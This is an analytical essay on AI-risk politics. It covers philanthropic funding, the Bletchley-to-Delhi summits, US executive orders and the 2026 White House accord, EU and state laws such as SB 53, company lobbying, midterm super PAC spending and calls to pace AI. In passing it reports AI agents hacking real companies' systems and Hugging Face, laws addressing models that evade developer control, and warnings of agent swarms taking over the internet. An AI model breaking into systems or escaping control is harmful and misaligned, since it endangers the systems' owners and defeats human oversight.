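If money decided the outcome, grants should have grown before papers and policy attention did, and the best-funded subjects should have grown fastest. The early history of AI safety fits the first prediction. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk the following year. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants for the field, according to Campos and Schiff.

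For years these grants produced few papers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records about $128 million in grants from 2014 to 2019, but finds only 351 safety papers in an online archive for 2021. By 2025 the annual number was 3,813, almost eleven times as many. Training researchers takes time, so some of that growth may be a delayed effect of the early grants, which may have paid to train people who were ready to study chatbots when they arrived.

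However, Coefficient's largest sums can't have caused the rapid growth in papers. The number of papers in the archive rose from 890 in 2023 to 2,191 in 2024, before Coefficient doubled its commitments in 2025 and planned to nearly triple them in 2026. Coefficient says it is giving more because AI has progressed quickly, AI companies' revenue has grown at an unprecedented rate, and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner.

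Comparing subjects within AI safety gives the theory even less support. The Genealogy counts the archive's papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and on closely related techniques. The number rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, yet the dataset contains no grants for this subject. Companies adopted RLHF because it made their chatbots more useful. Papers on interpretability rose from 69 to 657 over the same years, with only about $1 million in recorded grants.

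The grant data are incomplete. The dataset has no grants for dangerous-capability evaluations before 2024 and nearly $97 million after that, most of it in 2024 and 2025. Yet ARC Evals, now METR, was founded in 2022 and had staff to pay. The figures also leave out salaries at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose researchers have done much of the work on interpretability. The comparison therefore shows that a subject can grow without many grants from philanthropists, but not that it can grow without money, since AI companies can fund the work themselves.

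Private funding for AI policy started to rise before the public took an interest. By the Genealogy's count, annual grants for AI governance grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021. The total for 2022 was $10.3 million, and the following year it was $18.4 million. The grants almost tripled in 2022, although OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November that year, and they grew more slowly in percentage terms in 2023. The Genealogy nevertheless says that governance "exploded after ChatGPT". Open Philanthropy had also committed $55 million in 2019 to a new policy institute at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

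Campos and Schiff put more weight on the public attention that followed. ChatGPT made politicians and the public notice AI, and the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement then kept its dangers in the news for months. Demand for advice suddenly exceeded what the small number of experts could supply, and funders expanded their policy grants in response. This account is compatible with the earlier rise in governance grants, which had increased the number of people with proposals ready. ChatGPT and the events of 2023 then led far more officials to consult them.

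Public funding in 2023 mostly followed from the influence that concern about long-range AI risk already had. Britain's government, for example, put £100 million into an AI taskforce after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. The taskforce became an institute, whose grants and salaries then helped the field grow further.

The ethics community's record also suggests that a position can gain influence without a dominant donor. Campos and Schiff observe that government AI strategies very commonly include large sections on ethics, which they call unusual success for such a young field. The field achieved this while its funding came in small amounts from many sources. Such sections commit governments to very little, but the same is true of many official statements about extinction.

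### Spending that bought little

FTX's collapse is a rough test of what happens when a large donor disappears. The Future Fund had announced about $160 million at its launch. The Genealogy traces $18.7 million that it paid to named AI safety recipients, and estimates the full amount at about $32 million. After the bankruptcy in November 2022, some recipients had to give money back. Ahmed told Hendrix that while planning their study, she had asked her co-authors why it would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. Instead, the long-range position had its most successful year yet in public debate in 2023. This is weak evidence, because Open Philanthropy was still paying and much of the FTX money had never arrived, but it suggests that the events of that spring mattered more than the loss of a donor.

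Other money went to institutions that lost their standing in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, had donors for more than two decades and at one point a budget of about $7.5 million a year. Most machine-learning researchers never adopted its mathematical approach to safety, and in 2024 it moved from technical research to communications and policy. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed the same year. It had willing donors, but the Oxford faculty it belonged to had stopped it from hiring staff and raising money.

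Open Philanthropy's most controversial grant was the $30 million it promised OpenAI in 2017. According to Campos and Schiff, critics inside the safety community think the grant helped OpenAI speed up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that it hardly affected progress, because OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that it may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. These two claims are in tension, because a company that can easily replace a donor has little reason to keep listening to it. The grant did come with a board seat for Karnofsky, but he left it in 2021, and OpenAI soon had billions from other investors.

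Coefficient now says that its main constraint is its own staff's time, and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. This helps explain why it spends so much on courses, fellowships and career advice. If Coefficient is right, another billion dollars will add less to the field's influence than the first few million did, unless enough capable people join.

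## Which positions have governments written into institutions and law?

Governments have talked about catastrophic AI risk more readily than they have legislated on it. After 2023, however, the long-range position weakened in official declarations even as it gained ground in law.

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration along with the European Union, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. No later summit has come as close to the long-range position. But the signatories also listed bias and privacy among the problems to address. On the first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, argued in a London speech that present harms can also be existential for the people they affect, such as an elderly man who loses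 his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promise. The governments at the summit now gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety.

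France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce about €109 billion of investment in French AI. Some 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered access, labour and energy use but contained very little about catastrophe. The US and Britain did not sign. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He took the acceleration-first position with hardly any qualification. Britain objected instead that the statement contained too little on national security.

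A year later, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi focused mainly on development and access for poorer countries. More than 80 governments, including the US and China, endorsed its closing declaration, but its provisions were voluntary and undemanding. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

Some of this drift occurred because each summit's host chooses the agenda. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who convened Bletchley, took extinction risk seriously, Emmanuel Macron wanted investors, and Narendra Modi's government wanted a larger share of the technology for the global South. A new agenda under a new host is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind. The US refusal to sign in Paris is better evidence of a shift, since the US had signed at Bletchley 15 months earlier, though under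 another president.

### From "safety" to "security"

At the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the US founded an institute of the same name inside NIST, its standards agency. Both tested models by agreement with the companies that made them, and neither could stop a release.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. The institute kept its work on loss of control and later began paying outside researchers to study alignment, although many people read the new name as a retreat from AI safety. It dropped its work on bias, so the change weakened the present-harm position more than the long-range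 one. Britain's Labour government had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by the autumn of 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. It still tests models for cyber and biological dangers, but also examines foreign models for security flaws and defends American companies against foreign rules. The international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name at the end of 2025.

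### Washington's orders

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed concerns of both communities. It used a Korean War-era statute to require companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations of total computation, a threshold no model had clearly reached at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption, which the AGORA database lists among the order's main subjects in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

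Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed another that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. His AI Action Plan followed in July with three more orders, which Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises. The orders sped up the building of data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and required federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and "ideological neutrality" first. The plan left almost no room for the present-harm agenda, and called for NIST to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Although the administration was hostile to regulation, the plan left some room for the long-range agenda by recommending federal research on interpretability and on controlling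 AI systems.

It applied the same preference in its dispute with the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The department then joined a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against that law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

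In June 2026 the White House partly reversed course. Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

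Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. The order restored only part of Biden's policy. It invites companies to cooperate instead of requiring them to report, leaves out discrimination and labour, and tests for only one kind of dangerous ability, cyber. Responsibility also moved from NIST, which had housed the original institute, to the Treasury and the security agencies, which consult its director among other officials.

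### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the text, each company agreed to four things:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
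2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

The accord's subject matter, especially alignment, comes from the long-range agenda, but its method suits the acceleration-first position. It has no penalties and no threshold at which a company must stop, and it says only that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law "over time". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), compares it with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Those commitments included research on bias, discrimination and privacy. The accord's list of areas to monitor omits these subjects and mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

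The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this could raise antitrust problems, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If such suits succeed, companies that want to slow down together may need a law that allows it.

The White House has since added dates. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December the companies are to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These plans are more definite than the September text. But the companies can presumably replace the auditors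 they hire, and nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It began by telling the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in RedState, an openly partisan source. The most consequential item may be whether to legally require companies to notify the government of breaches and attempts to get round safeguards, a question in the group's charter reported by Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.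 The charter also includes a question about the consequences of excessive regulation.

The force's name can mislead anyone who measures influence by counting how often a term appears. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a federal document that uses the new term may now be about something as ordinary as a chatbot for passport renewals. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 9% of respondents favoured the new term and 53% the old one.

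### Duties in law

Binding rules reflect a different mix of positions from the orders and the accord. The table's "position" column lists the position each provision fits best, which may not be the one its sponsors hold.

| Law | Operative provision | Position | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies assess effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system | Present-harm | The EU postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 |
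| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Long-range, in part | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Present-harm | Colorado postponed it, and the Justice Department joined a suit against it |
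| California SB 1047 | Developers take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" and keep the ability to shut a model down | Long-range | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a plan for catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Long-range | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish a similar plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Long-range | Takes effect in January 2027 |
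| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers undergo safety audits | Long-range | Illinois enacted it |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Providers keep output in line with "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination | State control of content, with some present-harm duties | In force since August 2023 |

The EU AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Legislators added most of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. The Act itself defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover damage to public health or fundamental rights. But the code of practice that most large developers follow to show compliance names four systemic risks they must always assess, and loss of control is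 one of them. (The others are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.)

The delays of 2026 affected the other half of the Act, which covers high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, moved those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. European officials argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed relief. They did not postpone the systemic-risk duties in the same way. A company that trains a frontier model in late 2026 therefore has to consider whether people might lose control of it, while most of the rules on biased software won't apply to hospitals and employers for another year. European law still reflects the present-harm position. The Act's bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work have applied since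 February 2025, and the Omnibus added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

### What California gave up and kept

SB 1047 was the most ambitious attempt to put the long-range position into American law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the state could have sued developers who failed to do so. Governor Newsom vetoed it for reasons that drew on two rival positions. Like the sceptics, he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill considered a model's size but ignored whether anybody was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The ethics community had made a similar criticism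 of the pause letter. In the same weeks, he signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills, including some on deepfakes.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which dropped the duty of care. Developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow their own plans and report serious incidents, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Loss of control is therefore now a term in American law, but the law's threshold is far below extinction, and a sceptic could support it without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

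New York's bill changed in the same way. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after the sponsors accepted a text much closer to California's, without that prohibition. In both states, holders of the long-range position got a law addressing their concerns by giving up the power to stop a release. Illinois has added audits, which go some way towards checking what companies disclose. Crowell & Moring note that California followed in October 2026 with laws on how to validate AI auditors.

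Laws like these are still a small share of state AI legislation. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the tech trade group CCIA reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA has an interest in making the number look large because it wants one federal law to replace the many state ones. But few of the 131 dealt with catastrophe, so far more statutes reflect the present-harm position.

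It is also ahead on enforcement, mostly because of older laws. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The Dutch data protection authority fined the face-search company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024. No regulator seems to have fined a developer under a catastrophic-risk duty yet. These duties are new, though, and Crowell & Moring say state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees are becoming more aggressive in their investigations.

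### Congress and the states

Supporters of the acceleration-first position have had trouble getting it through Congress, even when they held the White House and both chambers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House asked again in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that offered a three-year freeze on state AI laws. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Soon afterwards 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

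Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on those subjects. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. If the bill passes in that form, it would apply the main disclosure rules sought by supporters of the long-range position nationwide without weakening California's rules. Congress had not passed it by early December.

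Opinions on such rules do not follow party lines neatly. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed rules on safety plans and incident reports much like California's, with added protections for children who use chatbots. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter, and it died in the state senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many things may have decided the primary, but the result shows that a Republican could defy the administration over AI safety and win.

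Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democratic bills on subjects ranging from frontier-model safety to data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights. Trump can veto any of these bills until January 2029, so the federal duties that become law before then will probably be ones he can tolerate.

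### China, and the argument from rivalry

China's binding rules deal mainly with the content AI systems show the public. Under 2023 measures, chatbot providers must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. The measures also protect "core socialist values" and forbid discrimination by ethnicity, sex or age. The long-range position appears in non-binding documents. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, which treats loss of control as a danger to prevent but carries no penalties.

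The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council announcing an "AI" one.

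Their latest meeting was in Shenzhen in November 2026. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, though he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, so it would be hard to hold either side to it. In Shenzhen Trump also said that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and called the technology "almost completely good".

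Rivalry with China is the reason American officials give most often for avoiding strict rules, and it led Trump to shorten the review period in his order on testing frontier models. He was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony, explaining that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead, as quoted by binarybreakaway (2026) in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. The order he signed 12 days later kept the voluntary testing scheme, but the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

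Other evidence suggests that rivalry with China explains less than officials claim. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 processors to China under licence, which is hard to reconcile with its view that the race is decisive. California, New York and Illinois passed laws during the same race, and most of the competing companies are based in California. The EU is not competing with China for the frontier, but it postponed its rules because European officials were worried about investment and growth in general. The administration's dispute with Colorado was about discrimination, which has little to do with rivalry with China.

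Rivalry can also lead to restrictions. The toughest federal controls on AI are the chip export limits the US introduced in 2022, and Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push in November 2026 to tighten them. A senator can support those limits out of fear of either superintelligence or China. Overall, rivalry seems to make American politicians unwilling to accept rules that would delay a release, while leaving them free to accept disclosure, security testing and export controls on hardware.

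### What legislators believe

There is little direct evidence of what legislators believe, and their votes are a poor substitute. The senators who voted 99 to 1 may have been defending states' rights, or laws that protect children or musicians. The best relevant survey of policymakers is by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, who questioned American local officials in 2022 and 2023. The risks these officials expected were mostly surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. A majority wanted regulation, and support among Republicans rose from a minority to a majority between the two rounds. But local officials do not write federal law, and the survey is now three years old.

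By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This shows that the long-range position has support in Parliament, but the count doesn't cover the views of those who didn't sign. Few members of Congress publicly go as far as Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wrote in November 2026 that Congress should pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence".

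The elections don't clearly show what voters believe about long-range AI risk. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question asked about the two together, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing a local data centre and also called for a pause on AI development. His voters may have been worried about electricity bills, superintelligence or both.

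At a panel in December 2026, Fiefia said he wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He did not address which risks should come first. Many other legislators may also divide the risks between levels of government without ranking them. Researchers could check this in the published transcripts of congressional AI hearings, but no study seems to have sorted members' statements by the kind of danger they put first.

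## How do AI companies affect which view gains ground?

The companies that build frontier AI lobby on the laws that would bind them, and they employ many of the researchers who study AI's dangers. Critics accuse them of spreading fear of extinction to make their products sound powerful and to justify rules that only big firms can afford. Critics also accuse them of lobbying mostly against rules based on that fear, an accusation that is hard to reconcile with the first.

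The accusation of fear-mongering comes mainly from opponents of regulation. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen applied an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to AI. Yandle had observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers to gain customers. Andreessen cast safety researchers as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

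The advantage would come from fixed costs. If a law made every developer spend $5 million a year on audits and reports, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. The argument fails if the law exempts small developers, as the main American bills did. For example, Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes a version of New York's RAISE Act that applied to companies with more than $100 million in revenue. A revenue-based exemption doesn't address the computer scientist Andrew Ng's narrower worry that liability rules would stop companies from releasing open models on which small firms depend.

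If the capture claim is right, large companies should support strict rules, resist exemptions for small rivals, and talk about extinction mainly where doing so does them no harm. If they mostly lobby against such rules, they should turn against a proposal once it is written in enforceable terms, and spend money to defeat the politicians who wrote it.

### When there was a bill

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models without slowing down small start-ups. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, the company had argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and it objected to amendments that might have put general-purpose models in that category. The final Act did not automatically classify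 general-purpose models as high-risk.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the high-risk rules came largely from the present-harm position. A company could oppose those rules and still want dangerous models to require licences.

California's SB 1047 was a better test because it addressed catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, Google objected to it, and Andreessen's investment firm campaigned against it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments that would have removed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After Senator Scott Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) counts Anthropic among the bill's public opponents, but that leaves out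 Amodei's letter. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies, including OpenAI and Meta, asked the governor to sign the bill.

This record does not fit the capture claim well. The law was strict, was based on fear of catastrophe, and spared small developers, yet most of the companies it would have covered tried to stop or weaken it.

The companies objected less to the milder SB 53. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead of imposing separate duties. Anthropic preferred federal rules but endorsed the bill because "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). Anthropic already published safety policies of the kind the law required, so it would have to change little, while its competitors would have to catch up. That is a mild form of the advantage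 the critics describe, but the competitors were large companies such as Google and Meta.

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. Even above the threshold, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches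 draft bill*. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic's draft AI bill came from people who share the company's stated fears. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He added that even someone serious about safety might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse.

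Anthropic has particular reason to worry about that. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a risk to national security, a decision Anthropic is fighting in court. CNA also reports that in June 2026 the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft therefore suggests that Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a catastrophic model, but doesn't trust this government with a broad power to stop Anthropic's own models.

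### Money in the midterms

AI companies' founders and investors also took their disagreements into the November 2026 elections, through super PACs, American committees that may spend without limit on campaigns. The two main networks wanted opposite things. The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

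| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Amodei and other safety advocates; Anthropic funds a linked nonprofit |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
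| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The condition may make little practical difference, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation of AI.

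The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, a catastrophic-risk law, who ran in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June. Money from OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped defeat him, which is consistent with the claim about lobbying against such laws. But many OpenAI employees were furious, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million gift.

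Leading the Future's higher success rate, 85% against 59%, is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. That count depends heavily on crypto, whose main committee alone spent $166 million. The losses also came in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere, helped by the anger over data centres that Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

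The candidates' behaviour is more informative. Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas Republican didn't mention AI by name, which suggests that the network doubted its cause would win votes. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he still came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First helped to elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, so safety advocates' money helped a sponsor of a leading law on AI's present harms reach Congress.

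Leading the Future may not need popular candidates, though. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters of the acceleration-first position can therefore keep federal law as it is with 41 senators. To change it, their opponents need a House majority and a president willing to sign, as well as the 60 Senate votes.

### Calls to slow down

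On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and AI's abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately setting the pace of AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi notes that they asked for help preparing for a slowdown, not for one to begin, so people who disagreed about the urgency could sign.

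The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Their employers' replies differed more. Anthropic welcomed the letter and said its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI wrote that the world would have to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

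Regulatory capture could still explain the letter, because an agreed slowdown would protect whichever company is ahead when it starts. The signatories give a simpler explanation, that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company in that position may honestly want a rule for everyone and keep racing until there is one, but to outsiders it would look the same as a company that warns of disaster to sell its product.

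Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Days later, Amodei warned in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on pace, and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

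Altman agreed with him and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Trump dismissed the calls as "negative forces".

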